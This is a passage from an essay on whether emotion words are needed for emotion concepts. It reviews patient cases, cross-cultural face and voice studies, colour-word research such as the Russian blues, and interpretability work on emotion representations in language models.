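The most useful patient would have completely lost the ability to say, read or understand emotion words, but would perform normally on wordless tests of knowledge of everything else. LEW understood too many words to qualify, and people with semantic dementia have lost too much knowledge.

Brain damage may occasionally affect emotion words more than other words. Mason, Hameau and Nickels, in *Emotion Words in Lexical Decision and Reading Aloud*, describe a study in which people with behavioural-variant dementia had trouble with emotion words on a word-association task but not with other abstract words or concrete ones. But the disease also blunts emotion, and Mason and colleagues warn that the emotional impairment might cause the difficulty with words. A patient who lost emotion words after a small stroke would be more informative.

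Researchers could ask such a patient to sort silent film clips of a woman kicking a vending machine, a man smiling coldly at someone who has insulted him, a child glaring at her brother, and people who are afraid. They would teach him the task by demonstration, using an equally abstract distinction unrelated to emotion, such as the one between gifts and loans. They would also need to record how he reacted when someone insulted or threatened him, because sorting clips tests only how he perceives other people.

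If he grouped the angry people together, apart from the frightened ones, words could not be a necessary part of an adult's concept of anger. A failure would be harder to interpret. If he could sort gifts from loans but not anger from fear, even with pictures or reminders of his own past, the constitutive reading would gain a good deal of support, but the word might still have been only a sustaining cause of the concept. The researchers could then try to teach him a made-up word for the angry clips. If he then grouped new examples correctly, and a coloured sticker used in the same way had no such effect, that would be the best evidence so far that a word can hold the varied instances of an emotion together as one category.

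## Do people whose language lacks an emotion word still see that emotion as distinct?

Speakers of a language with no word for a particular emotion never had the word and have healthy brains, unlike people with brain damage, who have lost words they once relied on. If these speakers still see the emotion as distinct from similar ones, people don't need the word to learn the distinction or to keep using it.

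Sauter thinks researchers have been too quick to assume what people see when their language lacks an emotion word. Sauter separates three levels: the words in a language, the concepts its speakers have, and the categories they perceive in faces and voices. Theorists have often drawn conclusions about one level from another, and have sometimes reached opposite conclusions. The psychologist Robert Plutchik argued in 1980 that words like "angry" and "afraid" stand for universal experiences because they appear in all languages. The philosopher Rom Harré argued in 1986 that cultures with different emotion vocabularies must have different emotions. Sauter accepts neither inference. A concept can exist without a word, and Sauter thinks this is why English speakers are so pleased when they first come across "schadenfreude".

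The word people choose for a face can differ from the emotion they see in it. In one experiment, people saw a scowling face and had to choose from a list that included "disgust" but not "anger". Many called the face disgusted. Lindquist and Gendron argue in *What's in a Word?* that the label made them perceive disgust. But someone whose list lacks the right word may pick the nearest one without seeing the face any differently. We can't tell from her answer which happened, and *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* finds that almost all studies of emotion perception rely on answers of this kind.

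Sauter's view could be a rule that researchers should test whether the levels match instead of assuming they do, which constructionists could accept. It could also be a claim that the levels are largely separate in the mind, which needs evidence.

### Faces between anger and disgust

The most direct evidence comes from morphed faces. A computer blends photographs of an angry face and a disgusted face in equal steps. One blend might be 80% angry and 20% disgusted, the next 60% and 40%, and the next 40% and 60%. Somewhere near the middle, people stop calling the face angry and start calling it disgusted. If they find it easier to tell apart two neighbouring blends on opposite sides of that point than two on the same side, their perception is categorical.

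Sauter, Le Guen and Haun (2011), in *Categorical perception of emotional facial expressions does not require lexical categories*, compared German speakers with speakers of Yucatec Maya, a language of southern Mexico that has no separate words for anger and disgust. When participants named faces in their own words, only the German speakers distinguished the two expressions. In the main task, participants saw a face and, after a delay, chose which of two faces matched it. Both groups showed categorical perception to the same degree, and the effect was as large for emotions without separate names as for emotions with them.

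This is a problem for the idea that categorical perception arises because people silently name each face they see, which would make two faces with different names easier to tell apart than two with the same name. The Maya speakers had no separate words for anger and disgust. If the Germans had been relying on theirs, they should have shown a larger effect for that pair than the Maya speakers did. The words might still have made a small contribution that the experiment missed.

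Affect can't easily explain the result, since anger and disgust are both unpleasant and usually both high in arousal. But constructionists can reply, as they do about infants, that the Maya speakers were responding to features of the posed faces and didn't necessarily see two different emotions.

The reply is reasonable, but it also weakens some of the evidence constructionists cite. In those experiments, words changed how well people told posed faces apart, which shows less about emotion if telling such faces apart isn't the same as seeing emotion.

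Another weakness of the method is that equal steps in a blend may not look equal, because halfway along, a lip may lift far enough to show the teeth. Speakers of any language would notice that. Researchers could check by turning the blends upside down, which makes expressions harder to read but leaves the physical differences unchanged. If people were still better at telling faces apart in the middle of the blend, the images themselves would probably be responsible.

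Sauter, Le Guen and Haun took their results to support the view that emotions are biologically evolved mechanisms. But Germans and Maya speakers could also have learned the same distinction from the faces around them, and Sauter's later review cites a proposal that people learn it this way.

### Can a boundary form without a name?

A computer model shows how such learning might work. "EMPATH" (2002), by Matthew Dailey and colleagues, describes a neural network that learned to classify photographs of faces into six emotions. The network processed only images, not language, yet it showed categorical perception of morphed faces much as people do. Sauter cites it, along with the infants who seemed to perceive happy and fearful faces categorically, as evidence that language isn't necessary for categorical perception.

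However, the researchers trained the network by giving it the correct category for each photograph. It never received the word "anger", but it did receive a signal that all the angry faces shared, and constructionists think a word provides such a signal for a child. The network shows that learning to sort faces can produce a perceptual boundary, but not that a learner would form those six groups without being told which faces belong together.

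Lindquist and colleagues cite a chimpanzee experiment by Jennifer Fugate, Harold Gouzoules and Barrett (2010) in support of the glue hypothesis. The experiment was meant to test whether names make a difference. Leshin, Carter and colleagues still cite it in *Language Access Differentially Alters Functional Connectivity During Emotion Perception Across Cultures* as evidence that words can produce categorical perception.

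Sauter disagrees because participants were no better at telling apart expressions from different categories than expressions from the same category, whether or not they had learned nonsense words. That advantage is the usual test for categorical perception, and neither group showed it, so the experiment is poor evidence that words create perceptual boundaries.

Sauter also goes too far in counting the missing effect as support for the view that language doesn't cause categorical perception. People who learned the faces without words didn't show the effect either, so the same reasoning would also support the view that learning from faces alone doesn't cause it. Perhaps neither group had enough training.

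A 2018 experiment by Doyle and Lindquist, also described by Leshin and colleagues, may be more useful. People learned unfamiliar facial expressions, some with nonsense words and some without. When they later saw another face with one of these words, they saw it as more like the faces they had learned. The effect was significantly smaller if they had first learned the expressions without words. The word seems to have changed how the face looked, or at least how people remembered or judged it. That fits the causal reading, and Sauter's view allows for it.

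### Keeping words busy

Researchers can also try to stop people from using the words they have. In 2000 Debi Roberson and Jules Davidoff gave people a distracting task between seeing a face and choosing its match from a pair. People are usually better at choosing when the two faces belong to different emotion categories. A verbal task removed that advantage, but a nonverbal one did not. Roberson and Davidoff suggested that people store a face partly as an example of a named category. Someone who has stored "angry" along with the picture can easily reject a disgusted face, but the word won't help her choose between two angry ones.

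In 2007, however, Roberson and colleagues found that verbal interference removed categorical perception when they grouped trials by type of interference, but not when they mixed the types. Sauter argues that if categorical perception depended on naming, verbal interference should always remove it. Since it didn't, Sauter thinks words probably affect a later stage, such as deciding on an answer.

But the mixed trials don't clearly show categorical perception without words. The distraction came after the face, so people may have already named the face. In a block, they would soon learn that a verbal task was coming and might stop naming the faces. In a mixed series they couldn't predict this, and a name they had already stored might survive the distraction. Sauter has a partial answer, because in one of Roberson and Davidoff's colour experiments, verbal interference had no effect if it was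 present only while people were taking in the colour.

If people do name faces while remembering them, the German speakers probably did so in the 2011 study. Naming would then be one way to produce categorical perception, and the Maya speakers would have produced it another way. Words might contribute to categorical perception in people who have them without being necessary for it, which would fit better with words being an optional ingredient of emotion than an essential one.

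### Sorting faces in Namibia

In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) used a broader test of emotion perception than matching two photographs. They asked 54 Himba herders from remote north-western Namibia and 67 visitors to a Boston museum to sort 36 photographs by what the people in them were feeling. The photographs showed six African Americans, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral expression.

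Half the participants in each group sorted the faces freely. The others heard the six emotion words, or their Herero translations, before they started and again after every six cards. The researchers counted how often each pair of photographs was put in the same pile and used a computer to find the six most natural clusters in each condition.

| Participants | Faces with a fairly clean cluster after free sorting | Faces with a fairly clean cluster after hearing the words |
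|---|---|---|
| American | Smiling, scowling, wide-eyed, neutral | All six types |
| Himba | Smiling, wide-eyed, neutral | Smiling, wide-eyed |

When the Himba sorted freely, they mixed scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. Americans used an average of 4.5 words such as "sadness" or "disgust" to name their piles, while the Himba used 0.8 and more often described actions, such as laughing or looking at something.

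Supplying words helped the Americans separate sadness from disgust, which they had mixed when sorting freely. They had known both words since childhood, so knowing a word is evidently not the same as using it. The words had a weaker and less clear effect on the Himba, who now put more of the unpleasant faces with the neutral ones. On a simpler measure of how consistently people grouped the faces, the words raised the average across both cultures from 54% to 59%, not quite a significant increase (p = 0.067).

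These results count against the idea that everyone automatically sees the same six emotions in these faces. They also count against the deterministic reading, because the Himba had a translation for every English word and still sorted differently. But because no word was missing, the study doesn't test what happens when a language lacks one. Gendron and colleagues suggest that some of the translations may be recent borrowings, just as the Herero word for blue, "burou", comes from German. If so, the words might not yet be closely tied to what the Himba know about emotion. The posed American expressions may also have meant little to them.

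On Sauter's account, the Maya and Himba results are compatible because Maya speakers showed that they could see a difference, whereas the Himba showed which differences they thought mattered for sorting people by feeling. Someone can tell a scowl from a wrinkled nose and still put both in a pile for people who are looking at something.

### An argument about voices

Sauter and three colleagues reported in 2010 that Himba listeners could match emotional sounds to short stories. After hearing about someone in an emotional situation, the listeners chose which of two sounds that person would make, and did better than chance. Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations*, used a similar procedure with other Himba, but their listeners succeeded only when one sound was pleasant and the other unpleasant.

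In 2015 Sauter's team replied that, in a new analysis of its own data, pleasantness did not explain the listeners' success. The team added that listeners could replay each story until they could say in their own words how the person felt, and thought this check on understanding might explain why the other researchers had failed to repeat the result. Gendron's team answered that the check had probably taught the Himba Western emotion categories. Barrett, in *Additional aspects of the Sauter et. al (2010) experiment*, calls it "a step that's rich in conceptual knowledge".

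The check is useful because a listener who misunderstands a story can't be expected to choose the right sound for it. But explaining that someone is afraid also brings fear to mind, and constructionists think this knowledge is what lets a listener hear fear in a scream. Researchers could settle part of the dispute by randomly assigning people to do the check or skip it, though this would test the effect of concepts rather than of missing words.

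In *Context Facilitates Performance on a Classic Cross-Cultural Emotion Perception Task*, Hoemann, Crittenden and colleagues (2018) made up sounds for six emotion categories that English doesn't name and nobody considers universal. Americans, Chinese people and Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania still matched the sounds to stories better than chance. Success on a matching task therefore doesn't show that an emotion is universal. The result also suggests that a short description can partly replace a familiar word, as does Barrett's example of the empty bag of chips. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, which gave participants less guidance, found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in faces.

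### One word for two feelings

Other languages, like Yucatec Maya, also use one word where English uses two. Joshua Jackson, Lindquist and colleagues examined such overlaps across 2,474 languages in "Emotion Semantics Show Both Cultural Variation and Universal Structure" (2019). Persian has a word that can mean grief or regret, and a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one that can mean grief or anxiety. The pattern of overlaps varied widely between language families, although pleasantness and activation helped to organise it in all of them.

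These overlaps are good evidence that emotion words differ in meaning, even those that dictionaries treat as translations of each other, but much weaker evidence about how people perceive emotions. English speakers, for example, call both chillies and stoves "hot" without confusing the two sensations.

Leshin and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 Chinese and 21 White American participants as they watched angry or disgusted faces after seeing either the matching English word or a row of Xs. In the Chinese participants, the word "disgust" weakened the coordination between an area involved in retrieving meanings and areas involved in vision, meaning and social understanding. "Anger" had no such effect, and neither word had one in the Americans. The researchers hadn't predicted a difference between the two emotions. Participants only watched the faces, so we can't tell whether the word changed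 what anyone saw. The Chinese participants had Mandarin words for both emotions, so the study tested priming in a second language, not the effect of lacking a word.

The Maya study remains the clearest test of a missing word, and it substantially weakens the claim that people need separate words to perceive a boundary between two emotional expressions. It is much weaker evidence about whether words are part of emotion concepts, because people may not need a concept of anger to match two photographs. Sauter suggests giving people who lack a word the same tasks as LEW, the man who chose the odd face out by category but couldn't sort faces into groups. If Maya speakers also matched faces well but mixed anger and disgust when sorting them, the word might matter for deliberate grouping even in a healthy brain. If they made separate piles and could explain what the faces in each had in common,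 they would have separate concepts of anger and disgust without a separate word for each.

Neither task would show what a person feels when her language lacks the word. The anthropologist Robert Levy described a possible case in *Tahitians* (1973). Tahitian had many words for anger but no ordinary word for sadness, and people who had lost or been parted from someone might say that they felt tired, heavy or ill. Levy thought they were sad without recognising it. A constructionist could say that they felt bad and interpreted the feeling as illness, so it wasn't sadness. If a man's heaviness lifted when his wife came home but not when he rested, that would show that her absence had caused it. A constructionist could agree that he was suffering from a loss and still deny that he felt sadness.

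## How good a model are colour words for emotion words?

Researchers know much more about missing words for colours than about missing words for emotions. Russian, for example, has no everyday word for blue in general, so speakers must choose between "siniy" for darker blues and "goluboy" for lighter ones. A psychologist can measure the colours on a screen, show the same ones to Russian and English speakers, and see who tells them apart faster. This has made colour the standard test of linguistic relativity, the thesis that the language people speak affects how they think or perceive.

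Constructionists appeal to this research because it makes their own claim less surprising. If a word can change how someone sees a patch of blue, it might well change how they see a scowl. Lindquist and colleagues introduced their 2006 satiation experiments by saying that colour studies had provided some of the clearest evidence for linguistic relativity.

### The Dani and the Berinmo

In 1954 Roger Brown and Eric Lenneberg found that English speakers were better at recognising colours that were easy to name. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay helped turn opinion against linguistic relativity with "Basic Color Terms" (1969). They concluded that the basic colour words in different languages name categories from a common set of 11, and that languages gain these words in a partly fixed order. The boundaries between colours vary somewhat from language to language, but speakers of different languages largely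 agree about which shade is the best red or the best green.

Eleanor Rosch Heider (1972) tested whether these best examples matter to people who have no words for them. The Dani of New Guinea had only two basic colour terms. Heider showed people a coloured chip and, 30 seconds later, asked them to find it among 160 colours. Both the Dani and English speakers were more accurate with the best examples than with other shades, and the Dani also learned new words for the best examples more easily.

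Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff challenged this in 2000 after working with the Berinmo, a people of Papua New Guinea whose language has five basic colour terms. They found no advantage for the best examples after allowing for people's tendency to guess them. They also found that people were better at recognising a colour they had just seen if the alternative had a different name. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* reports that English speakers did better across the English boundary between green and blue, and Berinmo speakers across the boundaries of their own language.

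All these tasks relied on memory, however. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that people could remember a chip in two ways, as an image and as a word. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* similarly suggests that someone who can't recall the exact shade of a green chip fills the gap with what she knows about the category, so she remembers the chip as closer to a typical green. On either explanation, the word needn't change how the chip looks while it is in front of her.

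### Russian blues

In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (2007), Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues therefore kept all the colours on the screen. People saw one blue square above two others and chose the lower square that exactly matched it. The wrong square's colour was sometimes on the same side of the boundary between siniy and goluboy as the matching colour and sometimes on the other side. English speakers divided the shades into "light blue" and "dark blue" at almost the same point, so they could make the distinction, though English doesn't require it.

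In some blocks of trials, people also silently rehearsed an eight-digit number, which keeps the language system busy. In others they kept a pattern of black squares in mind. The table gives average response times, in milliseconds, when the two lower squares were similar shades.

| Speakers and second task | Shades on opposite sides of the boundary | Shades on the same side |
|---|---|---|
| Russian, no second task | 1,164 | 1,288 |
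| Russian, remembering a pattern | 1,162 | 1,270 |
| Russian, rehearsing digits | 1,325 | 1,260 |
| English, no second task | 900 | 914 |
| English, remembering a pattern | 911 | 922 |
| English, rehearsing digits | 952 | 955 |

The Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when the shades had different Russian names. Remembering a pattern left this advantage almost unchanged, but rehearsing digits removed it. The English speakers had no such advantage, and neither group had one when the shades were further apart.

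Winawer and colleagues concluded that language affects the comparison while people are making it. If years of speaking Russian had permanently changed the visual system, a string of digits couldn't have undone the change. Language does have a lasting effect on how people hear speech sounds. Winawer and Witthoft (2020) point out that "r" and "l" become more alike to a child who is learning Japanese, and adult Japanese speakers still find them harder to tell apart than English speakers do.

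With similar shades and no second task, the Russian speakers were faster across the boundary than within a category, but less accurate (87% correct compared with 93%). Further analyses suggested that this trade-off didn't explain the difference between Russian and English speakers, but if the words had sharpened the difference between the shades, we would expect accuracy to improve too.

Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, looked for the same advantage in 17 Russian speakers in Aberdeen and 20 in Moscow, and found it in neither group. In Aberdeen they gave people 40 trials with each pair of shades, compared with 4 in the original study. They suspect the original effect came from the darkest blues, which are harder to tell apart. Pairs of dark blues would have raised the average response time for shades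 on the same side of the boundary, especially among the Russian speakers, who were slower overall.

This challenge is serious but not decisive. Martinovic and colleagues didn't repeat the conditions with a second task, and dark shades don't obviously explain why remembering digits removed the advantage while remembering a pattern didn't. Their screen in Aberdeen couldn't show 5 of the original 20 colours, and all but one of their Russian speakers there had also spoken Estonian, Lithuanian or Latvian since early childhood. Their main analysis also found no advantage at the boundary between goluboy and green (p = 0.81). One appeared only when they compared the whole spread of response times. Since their method barely detected an advantage at the boundary between blue and green, it could easily have missed one between two blues.

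### Which effects have held up?

Aubrey Gilbert and colleagues (2006) tested whether language affects colour perception differently in the two halves of the visual field. What a person sees to the right of the point they are looking at goes first to the left hemisphere, which handles most language in most people. In the experiment, English speakers looked at the centre of a ring of coloured squares and indicated which side the odd one was on. They were faster when the odd square had a different colour name from the others, such as a blue among greens, but only if it was on the right. The Psychologist reported that a verbal task removed this advantage but a spatial task didn't. Gilbert and colleagues suggested that language may filter what people see on the right but not on the left.

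That idea hasn't held up well. Martinovic and colleagues list four papers that report failures to replicate the difference between the two sides. *Categorical perception of colour in the left and right visual field* (2008) reports that Korean speakers had an advantage on both sides at a colour boundary that Korean marks and English doesn't. This supports an influence of language, but not the claim that the influence is confined to the right visual field.

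Words also don't seem to improve people's finest discriminations. According to *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects*, researchers found no category effects for shades that people could only just tell apart, but many found them for larger differences. Russian speakers' advantage disappeared at even larger differences. If these results are right, words help people use a difference that is visible but not obvious.

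Kapelle and Flecken (2025), in *Perceiving colour through a language lens*, reviewed 72 experimental papers published since 2000. Verbal interference usually reduced category effects in tasks that required people to remember colours, but the results were mixed in tasks that didn't. In one study of people who spoke Lithuanian and Norwegian, interference in Lithuanian produced a category effect. Kapelle and Flecken also warn that rehearsing digits strains memory in general, so it may do more than block words. The samples were mostly small, and researchers may not have published their failures.

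### How could a word change what someone sees?

The psychologist Lila Gleitman drew the opposite conclusion from the interference results. She argued that if speakers of different languages perform alike when they can't use words, their perception must have been the same all along. Lupyan (2012), in *Linguistically Modulated Perception and Cognition*, replied that language can affect perception even if the effect is temporary. On Lupyan's label-feedback hypothesis, seeing a green leaf activates the word "green", which activates the visual features that typical greens share, so the brain briefly represents the leaf as a more typical green than it is.

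We can use invented numbers to illustrate how this could produce the Russian result. Suppose blues run from 0 (darkest) to 20 (lightest), a typical siniy is 4, a typical goluboy is 16, and feedback moves each shade a tenth of the way towards the typical one. Shade 9 moves to 8.5 and shade 11 moves to 11.5, so the difference between them grows from 2 to 3. Shades 5 and 7 both move towards 4, so the difference between them shrinks from 2 to 1.8. For an English speaker, whose typical "blue" is 10, feedback reduces both differences to 1.8.

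| Viewer | Difference between shades 9 and 11 | Difference between shades 5 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian speaker | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| English speaker | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Either, with the word blocked | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Rehearsing digits weakens the feedback, and hearing the colour word just beforehand should strengthen it. Lewis Forder and Gary Lupyan tested this prediction in "Hearing Words Changes Color Perception" (2019). After hearing a colour word, people were more accurate at telling colours in the named category from colours in neighbouring ones, and slightly less accurate at telling apart two typical shades of the named colour. They had unlimited time to answer, and all the colours were visible. Seeing the target colour in advance didn't help, although it gave them more information than the word did.

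This fits label feedback well, though the word also helped people tell typical shades from untypical ones in the same category. Pulling every shade towards a typical one would make that harder, so the feedback must be more selective, perhaps strengthening the typical shades most. Attention could also explain the result, because someone who hears "green" may look for whatever distinguishes the greens. The word would influence her judgment either way, so the causal reading covers both explanations.

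### Colour categories without words

Babies have colour categories before they know colour words. In "Biological Origins of Color Categorization" (2017), Alice Skelton and colleagues showed infants aged 4 to 6 months one colour until it was familiar, then paired it with a new one. The infants treated only some of the new colours as different, and the researchers inferred from this pattern that they had categories for red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some of the category boundaries matched the way the early visual system compares signals from the eye's light-sensitive cells. The categories also resemble those many languages name, which suggests that biology limits where languages are likely to draw boundaries between colours.

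Katarzyna Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues (2019) described RDS, an adult whose left-hemisphere stroke left him with trouble naming the colours he saw. He could still judge whether two shades belonged to the same category, and did this much better than his naming would have predicted. Sometimes he worked out a name from other knowledge, for example that a patch was the colour of blood and so must be red. His case shows that an adult can use a colour category without being able to go straight from the colour to its name. But RDS had learned colour words as a child and still understood them, so his case doesn't rule out that words play a part in forming adult categories.

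Words may still help people pick out colour from an object's other features. Lupyan describes a group of people with aphasia who struggled to choose all the pictures of red things, but did about as well as healthy people at choosing things found in a laundry room. Their scores on a naming test best predicted this difficulty. "Red" groups a fire engine with a strawberry, which otherwise have little in common, so choosing red things is closer to what the glue hypothesis describes than telling two blues apart is. However, the studies of aphasia and object sorting described earlier found no consistent link with naming.

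### Why agents that talk agree about colour

Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme (2005) built the simulation mentioned earlier, in which artificial agents ended up with the same colour categories after naming colours to each other. Each agent first played a game alone. It saw several colours and had to find a category that fitted only one of them. If it failed, it made a new category or adjusted an old one.

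The agents then played a guessing game in pairs. One chose a colour and said its word for that colour's category, and the other guessed which colour the first had meant. After a correct guess, both agents strengthened the link between the word and the category. After a wrong guess, they weakened the link, and the listener adjusted its categories to fit the colour the speaker had meant.

Lindquist and colleagues take this to show that the senses and the distribution of colours in the world are not enough to give a community shared categories, and that language drives people to acquire them. But Steels and Belpaeme also simulated agents that inherited their categories and evolved over generations, and these agents came to share categories without talking. The simulations therefore show that communication can coordinate categories, but that evolution can too. In the simulation with language,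 words play a causal role, since they change categories that the agents could already form without them.

A more recent simulation suggests that words can change how a learner represents colours as well as where it puts the boundaries between them. In *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, some networks learned colour words on the Russian pattern and others on the English one. Representations of different blues were further apart in the Russian-type networks (an average difference of 11.93) than in the English-type ones (7.92), while those of greens were about equally far apart in both (7.08 and 7.05). Here again, the words are separate from the representations they change.

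### From blue to anger

Colour researchers can measure light, even if they may disagree about whether two steps between blues look equal. Sauter points out that emotion researchers don't agree about what a scowl is. Some regard it as a signal to other people, some as an arrangement of muscles and some as the expression of an inner state. Felt emotion is even harder to measure, because nobody can give two people a sample of dread to compare. If constructionists are right that a racing heart and a tight stomach could belong to several emotions, words have more room to influence which emotion a person feels than they have to influence colour perception. Colour words seem to matter most when colours are difficult to compare, so even if their effect is tiny, the effect of emotion words could be large.

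An emotion word can also change the thing it describes. A man who decides that his Sunday unease is dread may think about Monday's meeting, and his stomach may tighten further. His brain then has a different bodily signal to interpret. Kassam and Mendes found that a questionnaire altered angry people's circulation, which hints at this kind of loop. The colour experiments have no equivalent, because calling a square "siniy" doesn't change the light it gives off.

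These differences make large effects on emotion possible, but they also mean that the colour experiments provide less evidence for such effects. Label feedback draws a shade towards a typical example of its category. Constructionists deny that anger has a typical bodily state or expression, so it isn't clear what the word "anger" would draw an episode towards. They could say that the word activates whatever knowledge about anger fits the situation, such as the idea that someone has broken a promise. That is a plausible but different mechanism, which the colour experiments don't test. If anger does have a typical scowl and bodily state, label feedback applies more easily, but then the word is less necessary for grouping instances of anger together.

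Colour words also group things that are already next to each other. Roberson, Davies and Davidoff noted that languages don't have a basic word that covers yellow and blue but leaves out the green between them. On the glue hypothesis, "anger" is more like such a word, because it groups a cold silence over an insult with a kick at a broken computer. Research on siniy and goluboy may therefore help explain how words separate anger from disgust in a series of blended faces, but it does little to explain how a word could group such different episodes. The experiments in which infants heard "toma" are a closer match for that kind of grouping.

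The analogy gives the least support to the claim that words are part of an emotion. When Russian speakers rehearsed digits, they lost a small advantage in speed, but they went on seeing blue and still usually chose the right square. If emotion words were a necessary part of emotions, blocking one should have a much larger effect, leaving a person with only pleasant or unpleasant feeling. Lupyan calls seeing a green object a "hybrid visuo-linguistic experience", which sounds like a constitutive claim. But the hypothesis is that a word and a visual representation affect each other, which fits the causal reading just as well. Even if the word counts as part of the experience, the evidence from infants and RDS suggests that it is an optional part.

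Constructionists have a better case for saying words help constitute colour categories. A shade counts as siniy because Russian speakers use the word that way, as with Barrett's example of weeds. But the shade would look much the same if they all began calling it goluboy. Barrett claims more than this about anger. She thinks shared categories also affect what people feel and do, which the colour experiments can't show.

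## What do systems trained only on text learn about emotion?

People in the experiments described so far had learned about emotion both from words and by feeling it, and researchers could never fully separate the two. They can come closer with language models, which have no bodies and learn by predicting missing or upcoming words in vast amounts of writing. A model's training data can include millions of sentences containing the word "dread", but the model has no body in which to feel it. Whatever the model gets right about dread must have been recoverable from that data.

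Few current systems learn from text alone. Many also learn from images, and companies adjust most of them using people's judgments of their answers. "Text-trained model" is therefore an idealisation that fits some of the models below much better than others.

### How word use carries knowledge of emotion

According to the distributional hypothesis, words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Suppose someone counts how often three emotion words appear near "dark", "shaking" and "insult" in a small collection of stories, and gets these invented results:

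| Word | Near "dark" | Near "shaking" | Near "insult" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "afraid" | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| "scared" | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| "angry" | 0 | 6 | 8 |

The cosine is a common measure of similarity. To calculate it, we multiply two words' counts column by column, add the results, and divide by the product of the two rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts, which is 10 for all three words. For "afraid" and "scared", the cosine is (8 × 6 + 6 × 8 + 0 × 0) / (10 × 10), or 0.96. For "afraid" and "angry", it is 0.36. The score ranges from 0, for words with no contexts in common, to 1, for words whose counts are in the same proportions.

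The table shows "afraid" and "scared" as near-synonyms even if they never appear in the same sentence. Like a racing heart, "shaking" does little to distinguish fear from anger. "Dark" and "insult" distinguish them better because they concern what causes the emotions, which people often write about. The numbers language models use to represent words reflect the same kind of pattern, though the models don't keep tables like this one.

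Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much information about emotion patterns in text carry. A language model had written stories that each conveyed one of 12 emotions without naming it. Barenholtz used an older technique that gives each word a fixed list of 300 numbers, whatever sentence it appears in, and represented each story by the average of its words' numbers, ignoring word order. These averages identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, depending on which set of word lists was used, compared with about 8% for guessing.

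Stories written without the word "desperate" still contain other words associated with desperation. In one such story, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest. But an average of word meanings can't represent who did what to whom. The average would be the same for a man who insulted his boss and a man whose boss insulted him, though the two men might feel quite different.

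In *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, Li, Su and colleagues, including Lindquist (2023), studied RoBERTa, an early language model that does take word order into account and had learned only by filling in missing words. It judged whether comments from the website Reddit expressed each of 27 emotions, with accuracy ranging from 68% for realisation to 96% for gratitude. The researchers left the model itself unchanged but used labelled comments to tune the questions they gave it, so its accuracy depended partly on those labels.

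They then looked for artificial neurons whose activity tracked 14 attributes of emotions, such as pleasantness, and set that activity to zero. For 12 of the attributes, this reduced accuracy more than doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Li and colleagues concluded that language can in principle supply enough knowledge to tell specific emotions apart. They added that their results can't show whether feelings are rooted in language.

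Both constructionists and people who hold the communicative reading would expect this result. Even if words only report emotions that people have anyway, billions of reports would contain a lot of information about when people have them.

### Where blind people feel anger

*Embodied language of emotions* (Giraud, Marelli and Nava, 2023) used word patterns to predict where people feel emotions in their bodies. The researchers interviewed 126 Italians by phone: 31 blind from birth, 32 who became blind later, 32 partially sighted and 31 sighted. Participants said where in the body they felt each of 15 states, including anger, shame and calm. The researchers then calculated the cosine between each emotion word and each body part in a model trained on Italian text.

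The text-based predictions correlated with the answers of all four groups: 0.29 for sighted people, 0.38 for people blind from birth, 0.37 for those who became blind later and 0.40 for those with partial sight. The correlation was significantly lower for sighted people than for each of the other groups. But in a second analysis, which allowed for the same emotions and body parts recurring throughout the data, only people blind from birth matched the text more closely than sighted people did. The evidence that people with less sight rely more on language is therefore weaker for those who became blind later and those with partial sight.

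Even a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in people's answers. The groups' answers correlated with each other at more than 0.79, so people agreed on much that these word associations did not capture. They may agree because their bodies are alike, or because language conveys more about the body than a cosine between "anger" and "hands" can measure.

Blind people also feel sensations in their hearts and stomachs, so the study doesn't show what someone could learn about bodily feeling from language alone. It also isn't clear that language shaped what participants felt. Writers may connect love with the chest because they feel it there, and a participant who mentions her chest may be describing a sensation or repeating what people say about love. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants relived the emotions.

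### Emotion vectors in Claude

In "Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model" (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for representations of 171 emotions inside the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, known as activations. The researchers looked for the pattern in these numbers that distinguishes each emotion. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated their procedure on another model, and describes it in enough detail to follow:

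1. Claude writes 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, 205,200 in all, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms.
2. The researchers run the stories through the model they are studying and record the activations about two-thirds of the way through its layers. They skip the first 49 words or fragments, because the emotion may not be clear yet.
3. They average the activations for all the stories about one emotion, then subtract the average for all 171 emotions. The result is that emotion's vector.
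4. They remove from each vector the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues, which are unlikely to concern emotion.

If activations had three numbers instead of thousands, the average for "desperate" might be (5, 2, 1) and the average for all emotions (3, 2, 2). The vector for "desperate" would be the difference, (2, 0, −1). Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model is writing, or subtracting it to weaken the representation. In the small models studied in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), the added vector was 0.5% to 5% of the size of the activations.

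The vectors' largest pattern of variation correlated with human ratings of pleasantness (r = 0.81), and the second largest with ratings of activation (r = 0.66). *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude also had distinct representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. The vectors seem to represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text rather than a lasting mood.

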